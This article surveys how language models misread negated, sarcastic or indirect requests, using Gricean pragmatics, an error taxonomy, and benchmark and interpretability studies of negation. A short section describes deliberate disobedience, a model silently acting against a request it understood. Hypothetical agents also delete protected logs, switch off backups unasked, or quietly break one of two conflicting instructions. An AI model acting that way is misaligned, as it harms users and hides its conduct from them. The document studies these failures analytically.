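# How Often Language Models Do the Opposite of What a User Asked

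## What counts as doing the opposite of a request?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language, and people often don't say literally what they want. They may name the thing they don't want, phrase an order as a question, praise something that annoys them, or only hint. Language models sometimes take such wording literally and do the opposite of what the user wanted.

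How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that gets a request backwards gives a wrong answer, but an agent (a language model that uses tools to do things like edit files or send email) can delete a folder the user asked it to keep.

"The model did the opposite" can describe several unrelated mistakes, which probably need different fixes. Pragmatics, the study of how speakers mean more than they say or something other than what they say, helps tell them apart. Linguists and philosophers in this field worked on the underlying problem long before language models existed. People make some of these mistakes too. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), negative sentences take people longer to process than positive ones and cause more errors.

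### One request, four outcomes

Suppose a developer tells an agent to free up space on a server and adds, "Don't delete the old logs." Logs are files in which a program records its activity. The job can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Done as asked | Clears temporary files and leaves the old logs where they are |
| Inversion | Deletes the old logs |
| Omission | Leaves the old logs alone, but frees no space either |
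| Overreach | Frees the space, keeps the old logs, and also switches off the server's scheduled backups |

An inversion does the opposite of what the user wanted. An omission leaves out something the user wanted, without doing the opposite. Overreach is doing something the user did not ask for. Deleting the *new* logs would also be overreach. It would be an easy mistake to make, because the developer protected only the old logs and the agent may have inferred that it could delete the rest.

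Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposite. Two sentences are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, like "All pleasure is good" and "Some pleasure is not good". They are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "All pleasure is good" and "No pleasure is good". If a user says "Delete the old logs" and an agent deletes half of them, the result contradicts what the user wanted, but few people would say that the agent did the opposite, only that it did too little. Doing the opposite would mean bringing about a contrary, for example by locking every log against deletion. A sentence can also have several contraries, as the philosopher Peter Geach observed, so what counts as the opposite of an instruction to do something is partly a matter of judgement.

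A prohibition, an instruction not to do something, removes most of that room for judgement. English speakers take "The children aren't sleeping" to mean that none of them is asleep, and they take "Don't delete the old logs" to cover every log, so an agent that deletes one has done what the user forbade. The same lapse is therefore classified differently depending on how the user worded the request. A model that overlooks a prohibition tends to produce an inversion, while one that overlooks a requirement, an instruction to do something, tends to produce an omission.

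### What the speaker says and what the speaker means

The standard account of the gap between what people say and what they want comes from Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. In Grice's example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and the speaker answers that he is doing quite well and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has *said* nothing about prison except that the friend hasn't been there, but may have *implicated*, Grice's term for meaning something without saying it, that the friend is the sort of person who gives in to temptation.

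Grice explained how a hearer gets from the literal meaning to the implied one. The hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating. The remark about prison seems irrelevant unless the speaker thinks the friend may be dishonest. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so the hearer concludes that this is what the speaker means. To reason this way, the hearer needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, some background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. A hearer who lacks any of these may understand only the literal meaning.

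Most of Grice's examples concern information, and he conceded that his scheme needed widening to cover talk that directs other people's actions. His comparisons with practical help already suggest how. If a mechanic needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, "rather than two or six". Two would be an omission and six would be overreach. If a cook needs sugar, handing over salt combines an omission (no sugar) with overreach (unwanted salt), but it is not an inversion, because salt is not the opposite of sugar. Many ordinary mistakes by language models are not inversions either.

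Requests also involve what philosophers call force, which is what an utterance does, such as asking, ordering, offering or complaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share a content, the door's being shut, but differ in force. An utterance's force often doesn't match its grammatical form. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) discusses the sentence "I want you to do it", which is a statement in form but mainly a request in use. Here the speaker means the literal sentence and something more, whereas a speaker who is being ironic doesn't mean the literal sentence.

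Searle argued that some sentences work as indirect requests because they touch on a condition that any request has to meet. Someone who asks for the salt must assume that the hearer can pass it, and "Can you reach the salt?" raises that condition. In the paper's abstract at the publisher John Benjamins, the request is the primary act and the question the speaker uses to make it is the secondary act. "I want you to do it" works similarly, because a sincere request expresses a desire.

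Someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may hope for a yes without suggesting that they do so. For a question to count as an indirect request, the hearer must feasibly be able to recognise the speaker's intention. The philosopher Rod Bertolet doubts that indirect requests are separate acts; he thinks the hearer merely picks up clues to what the speaker wants. The dispute makes little difference to counting a model's errors, since the model has to work out what the user wants on either view.

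The last piece of theory is the scope of negation, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" applies to. "All that glitters is not gold" means that *not all* glittering things are gold, though read strictly from left to right it would mean that *nothing* that glitters is gold. "All the boys didn't leave" can mean that none of them left or that only some did. "All the old logs aren't safe to delete" is ambiguous in the same way, and an agent that takes it to mean that only some are safe may delete files that the user meant to protect.

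Speakers also put "not" where its literal scope gives the wrong meaning. "I don't want you to delete the logs" literally means only that the speaker lacks a wish to have them deleted, but hearers take it to mean that the speaker wants them kept. They assume the speaker has a preference one way or the other, so once the speaker rules out wanting the logs deleted, they infer a wish to keep them.

### Five places where a request can go wrong

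One way to classify errors is by the wording that triggers them. *From No to Know* (Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues, 2025) sorts negation into sixteen forms for researchers who work on models that handle text, images and sound. Eight involve sentence structure, including plain "not", double negation, tag questions ("You're coming, aren't you?") and negative commands ("Don't go!"). Two negate a word with a prefix or suffix. Three depend on vocabulary, such as "nobody" or "absent", and three on gesture, intonation or dialect. This is a good checklist for a test designer, but it doesn't identify the cause of a given error. A model can misread a tag question because it loses the "n't" or because it misjudges what a "yes" would confirm, so it helps to ask which step failed.

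A *polarity failure* occurs when the model loses the negation or attaches it to the wrong part of the request. (Polarity is whether a sentence affirms or denies something.) If the model loses the "don't" in "Don't delete the old logs", the request becomes an order to delete them, so the result is usually an inversion. In a visual example from Vatsa and colleagues, image generators such as DALL-E 3 kept drawing dogs with ears when the prompt asked for no ears, in both English and Hindi.

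A negation in the wrong place has less predictable results. "You don't have to restart the server" leaves the choice open. A model that interprets this as "You must not restart the server" won't restart it even when doing so would have helped, which is an omission. St Anselm was bothered by the same confusion in medieval Latin, in which it was hard to say that a man need not marry without seeming to order him to stay single. Dialect can also change the meaning of a negation. In African American Vernacular English, "I don't want no backups" asks for none because the second negative reinforces the first, though under the textbook rules of standard English the two would cancel out.

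In an *answer-matching failure*, the model understands the words but pairs a "yes" or "no" with the wrong proposition. Suppose an agent asks, "You don't want me to delete the old logs?", and the developer answers "No", meaning "No, I don't". If the model takes the "no" as rejecting the whole negative sentence, it concludes that the developer wants the logs deleted. On one common account, the meaning of a question is the set of its complete answers. A yes/no question has only two, and each denies the other, so picking the wrong one produces an inversion. Languages differ in what a bare "yes" confirms, which makes the problem worse for a model that serves many of them.

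Sarcasm leads to an *attitude failure*, in which the model understands the sentence but mistakes the speaker's stance towards it. Suppose an agent has just wiped the wrong folder and the developer writes, "Brilliant. Delete the old logs too, why don't you." An agent that takes this as an order and deletes the logs has committed an inversion. Grice's example of irony is "X is a fine friend", said of someone who has just betrayed the speaker's secret to a business rival. On his account, the audience knows that the speaker does not believe this, looks for a related proposition, and finds the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend. That is surely too weak, since the speaker means that X is a bad friend, which is a contrary, and later theorists have proposed quite different accounts of irony. Much sarcasm contains no command at all, but a model can still act on it wrongly. If it takes "Great,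 another pop-up" as praise, it may add more pop-ups.

*Force failures* go in two directions. A model can miss a request, which results in an omission. This happens if a developer remarks that "the disk is nearly full again" and the model only agrees, or, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, if it answers "Yes" to "Could you close the door?" and leaves the door open. A model can also mistake a question for an order, which results in overreach. A developer who asks "Why are we still keeping the old logs?" may want the reason, but the agent deletes them. Outright inversions are rarer here, because a misread force mostly leads to a missing action or an extra one, but they do happen when the question expresses a doubt. "Do we really want to delete these?" often means "Let's not", and an agent that takes it as an order to delete then does the opposite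 of what the user asked.

In an *execution failure*, the model interprets the request correctly but does not carry it out. For example, an agent may write in its plan that the old logs must stay, then forty steps later run a clean-up command broad enough to delete them. Breaking a prohibition in this way is an inversion, while failing to meet a requirement is an omission. Asking the model to restate the request is an easy but imperfect way to distinguish an execution failure from a polarity failure, since a model can repeat an instruction word for word after misreading it.

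### Refusal and disobedience

None of the five is a refusal. Grice distinguished a speaker who openly opts out of cooperating ("my lips are sealed") from one who quietly breaks a rule of conversation and so may mislead. A model that replies "I won't delete those files" has opted out. The user knows the files are still there and can delete them by hand. Counting that reply as an inversion because the files remain would confuse a disagreement with a misunderstanding.

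Deliberate disobedience resembles Grice's quiet violation. The model has read the request correctly and could comply, but it purposely goes against the request without telling the user. This can look exactly like an execution failure, in which the model restates the request correctly and then does the wrong thing. Only evidence of purpose distinguishes the two, such as written reasoning in which the model considers the instruction and decides not to follow it. Often there is no such evidence, in which case the act still counts as an inversion but its cause is unknown.

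Grice's list also includes the clash, in which a speaker cannot satisfy one maxim without breaking another. If the developer tells the agent to free 50 gigabytes but not to delete the old logs, and only those logs are that large, the agent cannot follow both instructions. The cooperative response is to report the conflict. An agent that silently follows one instruction and breaks the other deserves criticism, but not for misunderstanding "don't".

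### The inversion rate

To compare models, a raw count of inversions is not enough. Define the inversion rate as follows, with both counts taken over the same set of requests:

inversion rate = inversions ÷ requests whose plain affirmative version the model handles correctly

The plain affirmative version of "Don't delete the old logs" is "Delete the old logs", which has the same action and the same files but no negation. A sarcastic or hinted request may contain no negation to remove, in which case the plain version states the user's wish directly.

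An agent may appear to obey a prohibition only because it is unable to do what was prohibited, so the failure rate depends on which cases are counted. In a hypothetical test, an agent is given 100 tasks, once with an instruction to delete certain logs and once with an instruction not to. When told to delete them, it finds and removes the right files in 60 cases and searches the wrong directory in the other 40. When told *not* to delete them, it deletes them in 15 of those 60 cases. In the other 40, the logs survive however it interpreted the instruction. The failure rate is 15% across all 100 cases, but 25% across the 60 in which the agent was able to delete the logs, which is the better measure of how it handles "don't".

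On yes/no questions the bias goes the other way and inflates the rate, because a model that guesses will often give the opposite answer by chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, inverts 6 of those when a "not" appears, and guesses at random on the other 40. It gives the opposite answer 26% of the time, although its rate on the questions it understands is only 10%. Keeping only the questions whose affirmative version it answers correctly lowers the measured rate to 20%, since it will guess about half of the other 40 correctly. Requiring three correct answers in a row lowers it to about 13%.

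Omission and overreach need separate counts over the same denominator as inversion, because an agent that ignores every hint could have an inversion rate of zero and still be useless to users who hint at what they want.

A model's default behavior, meaning what it does when no instruction mentions the matter, can also make it look better at following instructions than it is. An agent that never touches logs during a clean-up will comply with "Don't delete the old logs" every time, even if it ignores the instruction. A careful tester also runs the clean-up without that instruction to see whether the agent still leaves the logs alone.

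## How often do models answer as if "not" were missing?

The simplest way to test whether a model ignores "not" is to ask it the same question with and without the word. If it answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", that is a polarity failure, because Madrid is the one answer the second question rules out. Researchers ran tests like this years before ChatGPT came out.

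Early results were poor. Kassner and Schütze (2020) found that models of the BERT generation, which fill in blanks rather than hold conversations, failed to distinguish negated statements from plain ones. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found that larger versions of GPT-3 and OPT did worse on negated prompts than smaller ones, although size normally helps. They suspected that large models treat a rare "not" as a grammatical mistake and read the sentence as positive. Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, had models fill blanks in factual statements, sort word pairs into synonyms and antonyms, and draw inferences. The results on the word pairs were almost random. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) built a test of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. According to the survey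 of earlier work in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), further training helped but did not fully solve the problem.

### The same question, with and without "not"

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues published *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, which applied the paired test to eight much newer models. The questions came from six existing datasets. PopQA and RippleEdits cover real-world facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds cover invented people, and GQA and PTR cover pictures. A program inserted a negation into each question in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What isn't the capital of India?"

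An AI judge then threw out questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or no longer a straightforward negation of the original. That cut 126,756 pairs to 105,048. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which brings in the idea of time. ("Who never influenced her?" is about a whole life, while "Who influenced her?" may be about one occasion.)

Each model answered the plain and negated versions of a question separately. The judge checked whether the plain answer was right and, only if it was, whether the model had given the same answer to the negated question. The result is therefore an inversion rate as defined earlier. This method also avoids most of the trouble with yes/no questions, because a model that guesses the name of a city or a person will seldom guess the original answer.

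The table gives the averages for each model. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Model | Plain question answered correctly | Same answer under negation, out of those | Same answer under negation, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 28% |
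| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 22% |

On questions they had first answered correctly, models repeated the ruled-out answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did not stand out, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model that anyone can download, did slightly better than both.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Luna repeated itself on 52% of the questions it could answer, but it could answer only about 52% of all the questions, so the error appeared in roughly 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, of all pairs. This is approximate because both figures vary between datasets. The 27% figure is the one to use for how often the error appears in this set of questions.

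However, the 27% is a misleading measure of how a model handles "not", for the same reason as with the agent that couldn't find the logs. OLMo 3 (17%) looks better than Sonnet 5 (22%) in the last column mainly because it knew fewer of the answers.

The rates also differ widely between datasets. Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% of cases on GQA's photographs and 65% on SynthWorlds, while Luna did so in 39% and 68%. SynthWorlds supplies only 840 of the 105,048 pairs, but it counts as much in the averages as PopQA, which supplies 37,426. Without SynthWorlds, the averages are still high, though Luna's falls from 52% to 49% and Sonnet 5's from 40% to 35%.

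GPT-5.6 Luna graded every model's answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 examples by hand, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repeat matched Luna's 98% of the time. This suggests the grading was generally reliable, but the sample contained answers from Gemma 3 12B and none from Luna, so it doesn't show whether Luna graded its own answers fairly.

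When models did change their answer, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. On average across the six open models, they repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, so the failure does not come from uncertainty about the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou et al., 2026) found a similar gap on a different set of prompts. Most models were near perfect on the plain versions and all of them did significantly worse on the negated ones, even though the "not" did register inside the models.

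### Does anyone ask what is not the capital of Spain?

Probably almost nobody seriously asks a model to name a city that is not the capital of Spain. Thousands of cities fit that description, and it is hard to see what a user would gain from hearing the name of one.

Grice argued that hearers expect a remark to have a point. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has no obvious point, so a hearer may decide that it is a riddle, a test or a typing mistake. A model that replies "Madrid" may be doing something similar, treating the "not" as a slip and answering the question people normally ask. Jang and colleagues suspected something close to this of GPT-3. If a model does this, its reply is a reasonable guess about what the user meant, although a careful assistant would mention that it was guessing.

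Yoon and colleagues deliberately allowed such questions. They instructed the judge to assess grammar, not naturalness, and not to reject a question merely for being unusual in ordinary conversation. This is a fair way to study negation as logic, but it means the 105,048 questions don't show what people typically type.

The typing-mistake explanation can't account for everything, however. Nobody types "by no means" by accident. And the skill that the test isolates, knowing the obvious answer and then ruling it out, is one that ordinary requests do call for:

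- "Suggest a Spanish city for the conference, but not the capital."
- "Which of these folders isn't in use?"
- "Recommend a restaurant near the office that isn't Italian."

In these requests the user has a clear reason for excluding something and often supplies the alternatives as well. Both should make the "not" harder to miss. We don't know how much harder, but small changes of wording can matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or with the word "not". On requests like these, Sonnet 5 and Luna would therefore probably make mistakes such as booking the conference in Madrid much less often than their rates of 40% and 52% suggest.

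### Picking out the right negation

A second kind of test shows the model a sentence and asks which of several others negates it. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, wrote 1,261 such items, using sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking dataset. Each has four options. If the sentence is "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the options would be of these kinds:

- a full negation, which is true exactly when the original is false (he failed to do at least one of the two things)
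- a local negation, which denies only one part ("He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting")
- a contradiction with no negating word in it, for instance one that changes a name or a number
- a paraphrase, which means the same as the original

The model is correct only if it finds the full negation of the sentence, which logicians call its contradictory. A contrary doesn't count, because it and the original sentence can both be false.

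The better commercial models did well. With step-by-step instructions and no worked examples, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 93.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.5%. Open models ranged from 26%, about what guessing would achieve, to 76%. The 11 native or highly proficient English speakers whom So and colleagues tested on 50 of the items averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. Part of the difficulty for people may be that the test follows formal logic, under which denying "P and Q" means denying at least one of the two. Someone who has never studied logic could reasonably pick something else.

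So and colleagues broke down the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that did worst in the paired test. In the multiple-choice format with detailed instructions, it got 49% of the items wrong. In 71% of those errors it chose the local negation, in 15% the contradiction and in 14% the paraphrase. Choosing the paraphrase is the closest equivalent to ignoring the negation entirely, because it is the only option that keeps the original meaning. The model did this on about 7% of all items and chose the local negation on about 35%.

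The model that gave the same answer with and without "not" in 71% of cases rarely mistook a sentence for its negation. Here it mainly struggled with the scope of the negation. A scope error can do as much damage as a lost "not". If a user writes "Don't compress the logs and delete the originals", an agent that applies the "don't" only to the compressing will delete the originals.

### Perfect scores on explicit rules

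In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) found two commercial models that made no mistakes with "not". Their test concerns rulebooks in which "not" can have several legitimate meanings. For example, under the presumption of innocence, a court treats a person as not guilty if nobody has proved guilt, but in other settings a lack of proof leaves the question open.

The differences show up when rules refer to one another in a circle. Take this set of four:

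1. A is true if B is true.
2. B is true if C is not true.
3. C is true if D is not true.
4. D is true if B is not true.

If B is true, then C must be false, because otherwise rule 2 would not support B. C can be false only if D is true, but D is true only if B is false, which is a contradiction. Assuming that B is false also leads to a contradiction, so no assignment of true and false satisfies all four rules.

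Whether A follows depends on how "not" is read. Under one reading, statements can have a third truth value, and A is undefined. Under another, a statement follows if it holds in at least one consistent scenario. There are no consistent scenarios here, so the answer is no. Under a third, a statement follows if it holds in *every* consistent scenario, which is trivially true when there are none, so the answer is yes. Under a fourth, A has to be proved step by step, and the proof attempt never finishes.

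Bao and colleagues generated 120 rule sets, turned them into English, and asked models for the answer under each of four readings, for a total of 480 questions. Software solvers supplied the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every question right. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except under the reading with a third value, where it scored 81%. The three open models did far worse. Qwen2.5-coder 32B, the strongest of them, scored between 59% and 74% depending on the reading, and Llama 3 8B scored between 31% and 67%.

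Shuffling the rules doesn't affect the logic, but it changed the open models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases, Sonnet 5's in 1% and Sol's in none. All three open models are fairly small, so these results are weak evidence about the best open models of late 2026.

Claude Sonnet 5 took both this test and the paired one. It followed four technical definitions of "not" without a single error, yet when a "not" appeared in a simple question it repeated its original answer 40% of the time. (The GPT-5.6 models in the two tests, Sol and Luna, are different, so they don't allow the same comparison.)

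Both results can be true for several reasons. The rulebook test is explicitly about negation. Its prompt names the reading to use, and the "not" in "proposition B is true if proposition C is not true" is hard to mistake for a typing error. The answer is also one of a few labels, and no familiar fact about the propositions competes with it, whereas "Madrid" follows "the capital of Spain" in many texts.

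Working through the problem also helps on the rulebook test. Bao and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that Sonnet 5 and Sol had applied the definitions correctly. They describe spotting a negation in ordinary prose and applying a specified rule for negation as separate skills, and the two sets of results support that distinction.

Familiar facts cannot explain all of these errors, though. In the paired test, Sonnet 5 did worst on SynthWorlds, whose characters are invented, so memory of the real world neither helps nor hinders. But the dataset's questions take several steps to answer. One is "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" Perhaps the model loses the "not" while it works out what Thorne's field was. That is speculation, and the dataset is small.

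Bao and colleagues tested the commercial models on artificial rule sets of one fixed size, and say that the perfect scores do not establish competence on larger or messier ones. The scores do show that Sonnet 5 can apply "not" flawlessly when the prompt draws attention to it, but a user who puts a "don't" in the middle of a long message is not drawing attention to it in that way.

All of these models are older than the strongest public ones of December 2026, so the rates may already be out of date.

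### "Should" and "should not"

The most alarming figures on negation come from two audits of moral judgement by Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun of Kenyon College, and they look alarming in large part because of the scoring.

In both audits, models read 14 short dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model then has to agree or disagree with a proposal, which may be "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two further versions also mention the goal, and the harder of them says that he should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. Agreeing with "should rob" counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing with "should not rob".

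The first audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covered 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Small open models endorsed the action 29% of the time when the proposal said "should", 80% when it said "should not", and 97% in the harder version with the goal. For American commercial models, the rates were 25%, 40% and 61%. Chinese commercial models changed little between "should" and "should not", from 31% to 27%, but reached 49% in the harder version.

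The second paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covered 16 models and found much the same pattern. The rate for its four small open models rose from 24% to 77% to 100%. The two papers had the same researchers and design and many of the same models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Unlike the first audit, the second had two trained annotators read 198 of the replies in full and record the position each one took. The automatic scoring had marked 102 of these replies as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of them (38%) did not endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed it. The scoring had therefore overcounted endorsements by about 62%, finding 102 where there were 63.

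The correction affects some wordings more than others. None of the nine scored endorsements of a plain "should" proposal were false, compared with 46% of those for the harder version with the goal. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine support for the action across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the harder version. By these estimates, adding a simple "not" did not increase support. The sample is small and pools very different models, but all three figures are far below 77%.

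Even if the scoring were sound, the raw figures would be ambiguous. An endorsement rate of 77% under "should not" means that the small open models agreed with the "should not" proposals 23% of the time, and they agreed with the "should" proposals 24% of the time. Models that ignored the word "not" would produce this pattern, but so would models that disagreed with about three quarters of all proposals regardless of content.

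Answers to the robbery dilemma suggest that models often err for some reason other than missing the "not". The open models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store. If they had simply missed the "not", they would have agreed about as often with "He should not rob the store", but they never did. The American commercial models showed a similar pattern, agreeing with the first proposal 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time. The models evidently reacted to the "not", but not coherently.

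The reply format may have contributed, because the second audit scored verdicts that models had to give before their reasoning. Among the open models' replies that annotators read, 32% contained reasoning that contradicted the verdict, compared with 5% for American commercial models and 3% for Chinese ones. Reasoning first seems to help. Elkins and Chun measured how much each model's endorsement rate varied across the four wordings. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it varied by 47 percentage points in the ordinary version and 20 in the version that reasons first, though the two versions may also differ in other ways.

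Models whose verdicts change with the wording are still unreliable advisers, and all 16 showed more instability than chance would produce. But the audits measured the models' opinions about what a third person should do, not whether the models followed instructions. Elkins and Chun call it an untested hypothesis that the instability carries over to following instructions, so the 77% and 100% figures are not rates of disobeying "don't".

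## Why do models say what they were told not to say?

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect on its calculations, or too weak an effect to change the answer. The reply alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers study open models, whose internal calculations anyone can record and alter. Their experiments suggest that the "not" usually has some effect inside the model, but often too little to change a strongly expected answer.

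### The pull of the obvious word

A ban on a single word is the easiest case to measure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer each, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". The prompts included idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and some deliberately strange sentences. A prompt could enter the test only if an AI judge that had not seen the intended answer came up with the same word.

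The model received each prompt in two versions. Both required an answer of exactly one English word, and one also banned the obvious word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted those that contained the banned word.

How often this happened depended on what Rana calls semantic pressure, written P₀. This is the probability that the model's answer starts with the word when nothing forbids it. To calculate it, Rana took each way of writing the word ("paris", "Paris", "PARIS", with or without a space in front) and added up:

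P₀ = sum of [probability of that spelling × probability that the word ends there]

The second factor makes sure that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't. Rana then fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If P₀ is 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and the curve gives about 6%. If P₀ is 0.9, the number is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and the curve gives about 39%. The table compares the curve with what the model did.

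| Semantic pressure (P₀) | Prompts | Curve, at the middle of the range | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The ban partly worked. In the bottom row, the forbidden word had at least an 80% chance of appearing without the ban, and it appeared 44% of the time with it. This 44% is the closest match to the inversion rate defined earlier, because the model would normally have given the obvious answer to these prompts. The violation rate over all 40,000 answers was about 23%, but that figure depends on the choice of prompts, which deliberately covered the whole range of pressure.

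The curve describes averages and predicts individual prompts poorly. For single answers, it scores only 0.165 on a standard measure of fit, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect. Some prompts with high pressure never produced a violation, so something besides pressure must also matter.

Some prompts also force the model to either break the ban or give a wrong answer. Water freezes at zero degrees "centigrade" as well as "Celsius", so that prompt has a second correct answer, but no single word other than "Paris" correctly completes "The capital of France is ___". Grice would have called this conflict a clash, and the one-word limit stops the model from pointing it out. A request for a travel article that never uses the word "Paris" leaves the model far more room, and violations may well be rarer there.

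All of these percentages come from one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. The upward trend probably applies to more models than the exact rates do.

### Does the ban itself suggest the word?

A user usually has to name a word to forbid it, and naming it might make the model more likely to produce it, an effect called priming. Similarly, psychologists have found that people told not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more.

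Rana tested for priming by measuring the forbidden word's probability again with the ban in place. Call this P₁. The suppression is then P₀ − P₁. If the ban takes "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.05, the suppression is 0.90, and if the ban makes "Paris" *more* likely, the suppression is negative. A prompt counted as a failure if the answer that the model built by always choosing the likeliest next piece of text contained the forbidden word. This happened on 624 of the 2,500 prompts:

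- In 249 failures (40%), the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough.
- In 205 failures (33%), it lowered the probability by 0.1 at most, or left it unchanged.
- In 170 failures (27%), it raised the probability.

Weak or missing suppression describes 73% of the failures, and priming describes the other 27%. Priming probably causes fewer than 27% of the failures, though, because the ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes.

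Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a prompt can only fail if the word is still likely.

In the 62 failures where P₀ was below 0.2, the ban *raised* the word's probability by 0.41 on average. This reversal mostly follows from the definitions, although Rana argues that it does not. A word that starts with less than a 20% chance can seldom become the top answer unless something raises its probability. The better evidence for priming is that on 62 of 1,004 prompts, a word the model would probably not have used became its top answer after the prompt had forbidden it.

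A more intuitive sign of priming did not distinguish failures from successes. Language models contain components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. When Qwen was about to answer, its attention heads gave more weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The revised version of Rana's paper added the comparison with successes, along with several other corrections.

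Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make a stronger case for priming. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, a topic and an instruction such as "Do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler. They report that the forbidden word became more likely straight after the ban, especially when the filler stayed on the topic, and they trace the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers. GPT-OSS-20B, however, showed little or no such effect.

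However, their main results compare the word's probability with its probability after the longest fillers, not with its probability without a ban. Models tend to repeat recent words, so a word from the previous sentence may be more likely than one from a thousand tokens ago, whether or not "do not" came before it. The results therefore don't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it.

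Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that forbid a concept with prompts that only mention it. They trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, and looked only at cases in which the model had obeyed the ban. At the last token, the classifiers detected a forbidden concept more strongly than one that was absent from the prompt. But the signal for a forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the signal for a concept that was only mentioned stayed strong through the later layers.

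A ban thus leaves a trace, though a weaker one than a mention does. The trace isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives needs some record of what to avoid.

### Following the "not" through the layers

Researchers use two methods to find where in a model a ban or a "not" takes effect. The logit lens converts the model's internal state after any layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had stopped there. In activation patching, researchers copy an internal state from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

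Using the logit lens, Rana found that the obvious word emerges only in the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. On high-pressure prompts without a ban, its probability reached 0.94 in cases where the model would fail once the ban was added, and 0.93 where it would succeed. With the ban, the probability ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score in both groups, but it did so more in failures, where attention also lowered the score less.

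Rana then used patching to copy states from the run without the ban into the run with it. In successes, copying the last layer's state raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which shows that the original state there had been suppressing the word. In failures, copying lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had primed the word. The result for failures probably overstates priming because of how Rana chose the prompts. Rana patched 50 from each of the five pressure ranges, half of them failures, so high-pressure failures made up only a fifth of the failures in the sample. They make up 70% of failures in the full experiment, and suppression in them was usually positive.

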